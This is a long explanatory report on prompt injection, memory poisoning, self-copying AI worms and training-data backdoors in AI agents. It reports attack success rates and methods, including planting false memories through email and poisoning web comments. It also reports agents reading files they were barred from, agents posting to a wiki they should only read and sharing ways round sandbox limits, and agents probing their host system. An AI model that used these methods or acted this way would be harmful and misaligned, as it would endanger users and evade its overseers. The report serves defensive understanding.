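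Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can adapt. Gray Swan has built an automated attacker called Shade, which improves through trial and error on the same scenarios later used in the test. Anthropic let it make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. A new version, with longer training, succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Adding software that inspects incoming material for planted instructions reduced the rate to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

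All of the successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's safety system hands over requests that look like risky cybersecurity work. About 64% of the requests in this test went to that model. No attack succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the safety system did not divide the requests at random, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been weaker. With the same protections turned off, attacks on Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and some of those succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

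Attacks succeeded less often against agents that did other kinds of work. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a test with a web browser, attacks developed against an older model worked 2.64% of the time without Anthropic's extra protections. With all the protections on, no attack worked in any of the 110 test environments.

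### Why the rates are so different

A model that resists familiar attacks can still be vulnerable in an unfamiliar setting. GPT-5.6 Sol gave way to 3.77% of the attacks in OpenAI's standard test. OpenAI also tested it in a setting where an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board, with messages encouraging it to do things like reveal private information. Sol followed the messages in 52% of the trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this second test to bring out bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often Sol would follow such messages in ordinary use.

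Instructions collected from the web have the lowest success rates, partly because their writers don't know which model will read them or what it will be doing. These instructions are useful for estimating what an agent ordinarily encounters, but they can't show what would happen if criminals started to put serious effort into the technique.

Fixed tests use attacks that have already worked on some model, so they are harder. But they get easier over time because developers train new models to resist similar attacks. Adding new attacks can reverse some of the apparent progress. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts in Gray Swan's test. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results, and the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also started to include handovers to an older model, so the new attacks may not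 account for the whole difference.

Adaptive tests come closest to simulating a determined attacker, and in some ways they give the attacker more advantages than a real one would have. Shade practises on the exact scenarios in the test and can fail 199 times without consequences. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know so much about their target, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. But Gray Swan trained the earlier version of Shade against older Claude models and did not retrain it for Fable 5.1, whereas a criminal with a subscription could practise on the current model.

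Protections outside the model also make hijacking much less likely. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a browser agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without the company's safeguards and 0.5% with them. The second figure is closer to what a customer would experience. One company's figure without safeguards isn't comparable to another's with them.

These rates don't measure a given user's risk of suffering an attack, because the agent would also have to come across a planted instruction, which is rare, and have access to something the attacker wants.

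### How small chances add up

A success rate of 0.1% can still be unsafe, because attackers can try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which grows quickly as *n* increases.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
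|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's predictions can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%.

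This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in 5% of situations and never in the rest. The average success rate is 5%, and repeating the attack doesn't raise it. Most real cases are somewhere between this and fully independent attempts, so the formula tends to overestimate the danger from repetition. An attacker who learns from each failure is an exception, because later attempts have a better chance than the first.

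The calculation is simpler for an attacker who doesn't care who they hit. If 100,000 agents read the same malicious email and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, an average of 100 will obey, even if their responses aren't independent. But many of those agents may run the same model with the same instructions, so the email might fail almost everywhere or succeed in thousands of places at once.

This is why a very low rate is not a solution for a product with millions of users. Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. OpenAI has also said that it may never be fully solved.

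### What a hijacked agent can and cannot do

A hijacked agent can generally do only what its tools and permissions allow. If it can only summarise pages, the attacker can make it leave out a bad review or recommend a phishing site, but the user still has to act on the bad advice. An agent that isn't connected to a database can't carry out an order to delete one.

A browser agent can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. If the user is logged in to a shop or an email account, the agent may be able to buy things or send messages in the user's name. A coding agent with a command line can do more damage, since it can delete files, copy the keys stored on the computer and install malware.

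Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and take action on the user's behalf. Removing either ability would prevent the theft in the email example. But it can be hard to tell whether an agent can send information out. Just opening a web address can leak private details if an attacker has gotten the agent to include them in the address.

The model's training may also lead it to refuse a planted instruction to write malware, as it would if the user had asked. Without additional safeguards, Anthropic's model refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a test of coding agents. Such training helps less against theft, because a model that mistakes the attacker's instruction for the user's has little reason to refuse to forward an email. OpenAI requires the user's approval for payments and certain messages, which gives the user a chance to catch the mistake.

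The hijacking normally ends with the session, unless the agent saves the instruction in its notes or passes it on to another agent.

A flaw in the software that enforces an agent's permissions can also let the agent exceed them. During outside testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw Anthropic's latest model exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a planted instruction caused an agent to use such an ability to bypass its own restrictions, the attacker could gain far more access than the user had agreed to give the agent. With Astra, the instruction would have to overcome the model's training to refuse such work and escape the monitoring that OpenAI applies whenever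 the model uses tools.

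## Can harmful instructions last, and spread from one AI to another?

Harmful instructions can outlast a session if an agent saves them in its notes, and they can spread if it passes them to other agents. Researchers have planted false memories in the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but self-copying instructions seem to have spread between agents only in laboratories so far.

### How an instruction outlives the session

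Developers often give AI assistants a memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves every session. The memory is usually a set of short notes stored outside the model, such as "the user is vegetarian" or "the user is preparing a court case". In some products the model decides what to save, while in others a separate program reads the conversation and chooses. When a new session begins, the software adds some or all of the notes to the model's context.

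A stranger's text can get into the notes in the same way. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without a memory might leak one invoice, but one with a memory might save the claim as the user's preference and leak every invoice from then on. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The saved note can be more convincing than the email because it is stored among things the user really said.

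The attack only works if the system saves the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately for six models. The researchers planted text in news articles, legal filings, computer code and other documents, then had the models process them. When the models managed their own notes, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about matters such as the user's preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change how an agent uses its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

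The software retrieved a false memory at least 90% of the time when the user later asked about something related, but at most 18% of the time otherwise. Agents that had the memory in their context during a related task acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. From start to finish, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, but in at most 5% of unrelated conversations or tasks. The attack therefore works in fewer situations but is also harder to notice, since a false preference for a brand would have no effect until the user went shopping.

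Pulipaka and colleagues also took 25 attacks that had worked in their experiments and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of the 25. This shows that the weakness exists in products people use, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

The effect is weaker when the memory is already full of ordinary material. Yang and colleagues tested agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. They planted one text in an agent's first task and followed the agent through a series of later tasks. When the memory started empty, the text influenced between 8% and 21% of later tasks. After the researchers improved the text for each system by trial and error, it influenced between 9% and 46%.

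They then filled the memories with around 50 ordinary conversations before the attack and gave the agents more varied work. The share of later tasks affected fell to between zero and 5.3%, largely because the agents had so many other notes to retrieve instead of the planted one. Most people's assistants have some history, so these lower figures are probably more realistic. Even so, the effects add up over time, and in the memory system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of the agents did what the attacker wanted at least once.

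An agent that acts on a planted note may record what it did in a new note that also contains the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. They suggest that an instruction repeated in several notes can look like an established rule. Deleting the original instruction may not be enough, so the owner may have to search the whole memory or restore an earlier version.

Developers can't easily avoid the problem by making memories more selective. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving a lot and retrieving it often helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Some businesses may want to exploit them. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned of "AI recommendation poisoning", in which someone manipulates an assistant's memory for profit.

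### Tay and Grok

Saved notes change what a model reads without changing the model itself. A chatbot whose model changed as it learned from users could be corrupted in a different way, and people often cite Microsoft's Tay as an example. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a weakness in Tay.

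Some of Tay's worst messages were sentences that users had told it to repeat. But Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it, and Tay seems to have reused what some users said in its replies to others. Microsoft didn't publish a detailed technical explanation, so it is hard to say how much of the behaviour was learning and how much was simple repetition.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had a similar public failure in July 2025, when it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. According to xAI, the cause was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. xAI said these included lines telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid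 of offending people who are politically correct.

The update was active for 16 hours. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the longer statement, in which xAI says the update made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, Grok was reading extremists' posts as it always did, but under instructions that made it more likely to imitate them. It would not have learned anything from the posts, and xAI could remove the instructions without retraining the model.

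Musk's own comments were less consistent. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, Maginative reports, he complained that hours of work on Grok's instructions had not solved the problem because too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level, which suggests a problem with the training data. Both explanations could be partly right. The update explains why the trouble started when it did. But instructions can only bring out behaviour that a model is already able to produce, and Grok's training had evidently left it able to produce this.

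### Do today's models learn from their users?

The big general-purpose assistants still appear to run on fixed weights in late 2026. If one seems to have learned something about its user, the reason is usually a saved note.

Training later versions on users' conversations and ratings can cause trouble even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some narrower products are retrained on user behavior much more often. The company behind the coding tool Cursor reported in September 2025 that it was releasing new versions of its code-completion model throughout the day, trained on whether programmers had accepted the previous version's suggestions.

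If a general-purpose assistant learned this quickly, messages from some users could change how it behaved towards everyone else, and the developer would have much less time to test each version. A hostile group would still have to outweigh the feedback from all the other users, and the developer could restore an earlier set of weights, as OpenAI did. But the developer would first have to notice the change, and a slight bias towards insecure code is harder to notice than flattery or Nazi slogans.

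### Instructions that copy themselves

Planted instructions can spread if they make an AI copy them to a place where another AI will read them. An early demonstration was Morris II, named after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built it in 2024 to attack email assistants that search old messages when they draft a reply.

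Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes how the worm spreads. The attacker sends an email containing the instructions, and the recipient's AI assistant stores it with their other mail. When the assistant later drafts a reply to someone else, it may retrieve that email and add it to the model's context. The model then writes a reply containing private information from the mailbox and a copy of the instructions. If the person who receives the reply has a similar assistant, it stores the reply and the cycle repeats.

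*Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) reports that about one in five of the emails the model generated compromised a new assistant. The researchers ran these tests in a controlled environment, not on any public email service. They also pointed out that such attacks can be detected because the model's output has to resemble its input. Their filter looks for that resemblance and detected the worm with few false alarms.

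Two years later, OpenAI found that some of its own models would also copy such instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) summarises the company's September report. OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models and find their weaknesses. In one simulation, GPT-Red got an agent that was answering an email to append the entire original message, including the hidden instructions, to its reply. In another, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file.

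These simulations involved GPT-5.5 and experimental models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In each one, a single agent made a copy, and no chain of agents infected each other. OpenAI put as much computing power into training GPT-Red as into some of its largest post-training runs, so criminals may have a harder time discovering such attacks. The company now trains its models to resist them.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmful instructions could spread from one agent to a second and then onward. The tests used OpenClaw, the agent with the ClawHub marketplace, on an isolated network. An infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade another to adopt its instructions. The researchers counted a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and then passed them on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from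 40% to 84% across five models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The researchers followed 90 chains for up to five steps from one agent to the next. Chains averaged 4.8 steps when each agent recommended a malicious add-on, and 4.1 when it shared a link. They averaged only 3.0 when each agent had to write out the instructions itself, because each model paraphrased slightly and the instructions gradually became vaguer and less commanding. Computer viruses don't degrade this way, because computers can copy files exactly.

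In another 90 trials, the saved instructions always remained in the agent's settings after five restarts. OpenClaw has an isolation feature that stopped the attack completely, but the researchers didn't find it switched on in any of the public configurations they examined.

AI agents can spread beliefs as well as orders. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* by putting six agents to work on a programming project and instructing one to promote a belief, such as that whales deserve protection or that AI should dominate humans. To find persuasive wording, they had another model write many versions and kept the ones that spread best. They counted an agent as converted only if its saved notes clearly advocated the belief.

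In one trial with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, many of the agents took up the cause of whales and started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project". A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one case the agents abandoned their work and began probing the computer system they were running on. Such a belief is closer to a harmful disposition than to a command, although it was stored in the agents' notes and not in the models' weights.

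These beliefs spread much less when they had to pass through an intermediate agent, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune to them. The researchers wrote the first agent's instructions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could start the spread from a web page. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

### Malware that uses AI to plan its attacks

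Newspapers also use the term "AI worm" for malware that uses a language model to plan its attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. A traditional worm has a fixed set of methods for breaking into computers, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws it exploits. The prototype examines each computer it finds, uses its model to work out a suitable attack, and tries something else if that fails.

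The model is freely available and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm takes over a computer that has one, it installs another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker devices send their requests to that computer. No AI company can cut off the worm's access to the model, because the worm doesn't use any company's service.

The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for a week each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public after the model was trained. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that the worm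 "can learn". It learns by reading and keeping records, without retraining the model.

A real company's network would probably be harder for the worm to spread through, since the researchers deliberately gave the machines common security weaknesses. They also made no effort to hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary measures, such as dividing up a network, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing security flaws, would still block it.

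The prototype poses a different danger from Morris II. Morris II makes somebody else's AI work for the attacker, so it can't infect a company that doesn't use AI assistants. The prototype can attack any vulnerable computer, even one with no AI on it. Its model is doing the job its makers gave it and has not picked up anything harmful from the internet.

### When an outbreak would keep going

Whether self-copying instructions keep spreading depends on how many new assistants each infected one infects. That number is roughly the number of assistants it contacts, times the chance that each obeys the instructions, times the chance that one that obeys passes on a working copy. The outbreak grows if the result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The following examples use invented numbers, and each starts with 100 infected assistants.

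| Assistants contacted | Chance of obeying | Chance of passing it on | New infections caused by each | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 70% | 1.12 | about 310 |
| 20 | 2% | 50% | 0.2 | none |
| 200 | 2% | 50% | 2 | 102,400 |

In the second example, the first 100 assistants infect about 20 others, those infect 4, and the outbreak soon ends. The assistants in the third example are just as resistant, but each contacts ten times as many others. Limiting how many messages an agent can send without approval may therefore prevent an outbreak just as well as making models more resistant. If only 0.1% of assistants obeyed and 70% of those passed the instructions on, each infected assistant would have to contact more than 1,400 others to keep the outbreak going. Few people write to that many others in a week, but an agent with access to a company's mailing list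 could do it in minutes.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar estimate from their experiments. They assumed that an infected agent meets five others each round, so it would infect an average of 4.2 (5 × 0.84) with the most vulnerable model and 2 (5 × 0.40) with the most resistant. They projected that even with the resistant model, about 95% of 40,000 agents would end up infected if owners cleaned up 5% of the infected ones each round.

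This projection is probably too pessimistic. The success rates come from experiments, but the five contacts are an assumption, and the calculation treats all 40,000 agents as equally connected and equally vulnerable. An agent that talks to the same five others every day soon has no new ones to infect. Owners would probably also react faster once they heard about an outbreak.

The size of an outbreak also depends on how much models differ in vulnerability. If 8% of assistants run a model that always obeys harmful instructions and the rest run models that never do, an outbreak starts as fast as if every assistant had an 8% chance of obeying, but it ends once it has reached that 8%. The danger is greatest when a vulnerable model is also widely used.

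### Has there been an outbreak?

AI systems appear to have had no confirmed, self-sustaining outbreak of this kind by December 2026. OpenAI reported in September that it had seen no effects of its self-copying instructions outside simulations. In June, the Hades malware left instructions for coding assistants in its victims' projects, but ordinary code did the copying. A small outbreak could have gone unnoticed, since people may not read everything their assistants send.

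However, agents have passed information to each other on the public internet in ways their developers apparently didn't intend. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity was on a little-used German wiki, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). The agents were apparently supposed to read the web but not write to it. They first managed to post on the wiki in late May 2026, and from mid-June they used it on a large scale to share answers to their assigned tasks.

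Agents that received a question later could look up what earlier agents had posted, so the wiki served as a shared memory that lasted beyond any one session. The agents also shared ways to get around the restrictions on their test environment. When a human moderator began deleting pages, some agents made backup copies.

The agents seem to have used the posts because the posts helped with the tasks. As far as the public evidence shows, this was not a worm, in which a planted text makes each reader copy it. The researchers who found the posts could not see the agents' internal reasoning, and they call their analysis preliminary. OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully because it had not seen the report before publication.

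## Can text planted on the web change what a model learns in training?

Yes, it can, at least in experiments. Researchers have added text to the training data of small language models and made them produce gibberish on cue, favour one brand over another, and write commands that would let an attacker run programs on the user's computer. An outsider would have a harder time, because developers would have to collect the planted text and not filter it out, and its effect would have to survive post-training. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, using models much smaller than the leading ones.

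### Getting text into the training data

Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker usually doesn't know which pages a developer will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways around this problem.

One attack relies on expired domain names. Many collections of training images are lists of web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was made. If a domain name has expired by then, a stranger can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections. To check that people still downloaded such images, they bought a few domains from each of ten collections and logged the visitors. In six months they counted more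 than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they never served any images.

Another attack relies on the way Wikipedia publishes its text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces twice a month by going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could estimate when the process will reach an article and edit it shortly before. Volunteers would soon repair the live article, but the copy would keep the false version. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) quotes a conservative estimate from earlier research on this attack that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

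Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten image collections, and six adopted a way to check that a downloaded image is the original. An attacker who altered Wikipedia would also reach only a small share of the training text, although developers often give Wikipedia extra weight. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of training text.

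Graf and colleagues studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. An attacker can post there without owning the site or knowing who will collect it. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would end up in the training data:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

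The researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many training collections, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They also replaced real comments in archived pages with a planted question and answer, about 38 words long on average. After they ran the software that converts web pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

The filters removed far more. Simple rules about things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the remaining pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. The planted comments apparently weren't the main reason pages were removed, since only 7.2% passed with their original comments.

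At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so a program could skip them, leaving about 6,300 to try, which is not many for an automated spammer.

Several other things make the attack harder. The 3.4% includes pages where a stranger can't simply post. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% accepted comments without an account. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, because the researchers tested posting only on their own private copies of WordPress. WordPress is the most common comment system, and they used default settings that allowed anonymous comments. They also used Dolma 3's training-data filters, and a company with stricter ones would let less through.

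To place comments in 0.13% of all documents, an attacker would have to try every page in the archive. Each comment would be a small part of its page, so the attacker would control less than 0.13% of the training text. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more documents than all of Wikipedia, but only an attacker who tried every page could reach that many.

The same researchers found that planting text through advertisements doesn't work, even though anyone can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. A page's own code usually contains only an empty space for the advertisement, which the visitor's browser then fills. Common Crawl stores the page with the space still empty. They found no text advertisements in more than a million slots on 330,567 archived pages.

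They also opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, which did load the advertisements. Most appeared in separate frames whose content is not part of the page's text. The little text that did appear was automatic topic suggestions from Google and stray bits of code, none of which came from an advertiser.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, even a 0.1% share would mean a billion tokens of poisoned text.

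The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (essentially a model's weights, whose number is the usual measure of its size). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and repeated each setup three times, because chance affects the results.

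They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the text that followed, which measures how improbable the text is. Gibberish scores very high, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

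The attack worked on both the smallest model, where the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and the largest, where they made up 0.00016%. One reason is probably that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo what the model has learned. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the documents' smaller share of the training data.

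The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean text between them. The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the attack needed about as many poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. However, strangers have much less access to fine-tuning data than to the web.

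The well-known figure of 250 documents applies only to making a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is at most a nuisance or a way for a website to make itself unreadable to AI systems. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks the main obstacle for attackers was already getting their text into the training data, not the number of examples they needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

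The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the comments in the study by Graf and colleagues had about 38 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need more than 8,000 comments of that length to match the experiment. The estimate of 190,000 pages also combines two findings that nobody has tested together.

Gibberish is also easy to remove by accident. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, gibberish remained in only 1.2% of them, and a trigger string meant to unlock harmful answers remained in 6.7%. But false claims in fluent English, such as the claim that one company's products are better than another's, remained in 65.3%, because rewriting is supposed to preserve what a page says.

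### What survives post-training

To get a backdoor into a product, an attacker needs its effect to last through post-training.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then turned the models into chatbots using clean data. They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Survived post-training? |
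|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the user's prompt, which may be private | Yes | Yes |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Prefer a certain product or state a false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish attack was the most durable. Some of the finished chatbots produced gibberish almost every time the trigger appeared, and the attack still worked when the researchers reduced the poison to 0.001% of the data. The attack on safety training failed. The poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give harmful answers, though they often broke down into incoherent text after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the full behaviour.

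Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German backdoor by training the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in the model with 6.9 billion parameters. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. But developers can't write examples that directly oppose a planted behaviour, as these did, unless they know what the behaviour is.

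This may explain much of the difference between the attacks. Safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, so it trains against a backdoor that makes a model comply. Ordinary post-training doesn't address gibberish after a strange string of characters, so that backdoor may remain.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave after a trigger, for instance by writing insecure code. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before they answered. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the model on a large amount of malicious data rather than through pretraining. An outsider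 with a website can't fine-tune the model, so the experiment is good evidence that developers can have trouble removing a backdoor, but not that text on the web can create one.

### From words to actions

Poisoned pretraining data can also lead an agent to take a harmful action, as Hu, Hu and colleagues found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that write computer commands, training them first on examples, then on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and finally with rewards for commands that worked.

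The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The command is always the same, but the attacker can replace the program at any time. The command can therefore do whatever damage the agent's permissions allow, including damage the attacker hadn't thought of when planting the text.

The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. The natural trigger was Anthropic's name in a file path. It could appear in a request from someone who works with that company's files, so the attacker would not have to do anything after planting the poison. The other trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, such as a log or a chat message. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the inserted text contains no instruction for the model to recognise and refuse.

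For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 new requests and let the agent respond to each one 32 times. In their main figures, a request counts as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 responses contained the harmful command. The appendix also gives the share of individual responses that contained it. The table shows both measures at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

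| Model size (parameters) | Natural trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Natural trigger: single try | Inserted trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Inserted trigger: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is a fair test because many users may run the same agent many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating whether an attacker will eventually succeed somewhere. The single-try figures are a better guide to what will happen when one user's agent encounters the trigger once. For the largest model, the attack succeeds about one time in two with the natural trigger and one in 55 with the inserted one.

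The inserted trigger also seems to make a few requests quite dangerous while leaving most safe, however often the agent tries them. If every try had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

The results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only by chance. The single-try rate for the natural trigger ranged from 1.5% to 25.7% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 37.2% to 61.8% in the largest model. An attacker would have only one chance with each model a developer trains and couldn't be sure of the result.

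The researchers checked that the poison was responsible. Models trained without it never wrote the command, and the poisoned agents wrote it in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to suspect poisoning. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

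The form of the poisoned documents made a big difference. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, while others mentioned the connection in ordinary prose, as if it were a routine technical fact. With the imitation conversations, the largest model's 92.7% fell to 3.2%, and its 10.5% fell to zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conversation teaches a model a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite. They suggest that a statement of fact teaches it something more like a belief, which it can still use after it has learned to be an agent. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show why the prose worked better.

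In these tests, the researchers counted a success when the model wrote the command. They did not run the commands, so nobody's computer was at risk. A second model examined a sample of the commands and judged that over 93% would have worked.

### How much of this poison an attacker could plant

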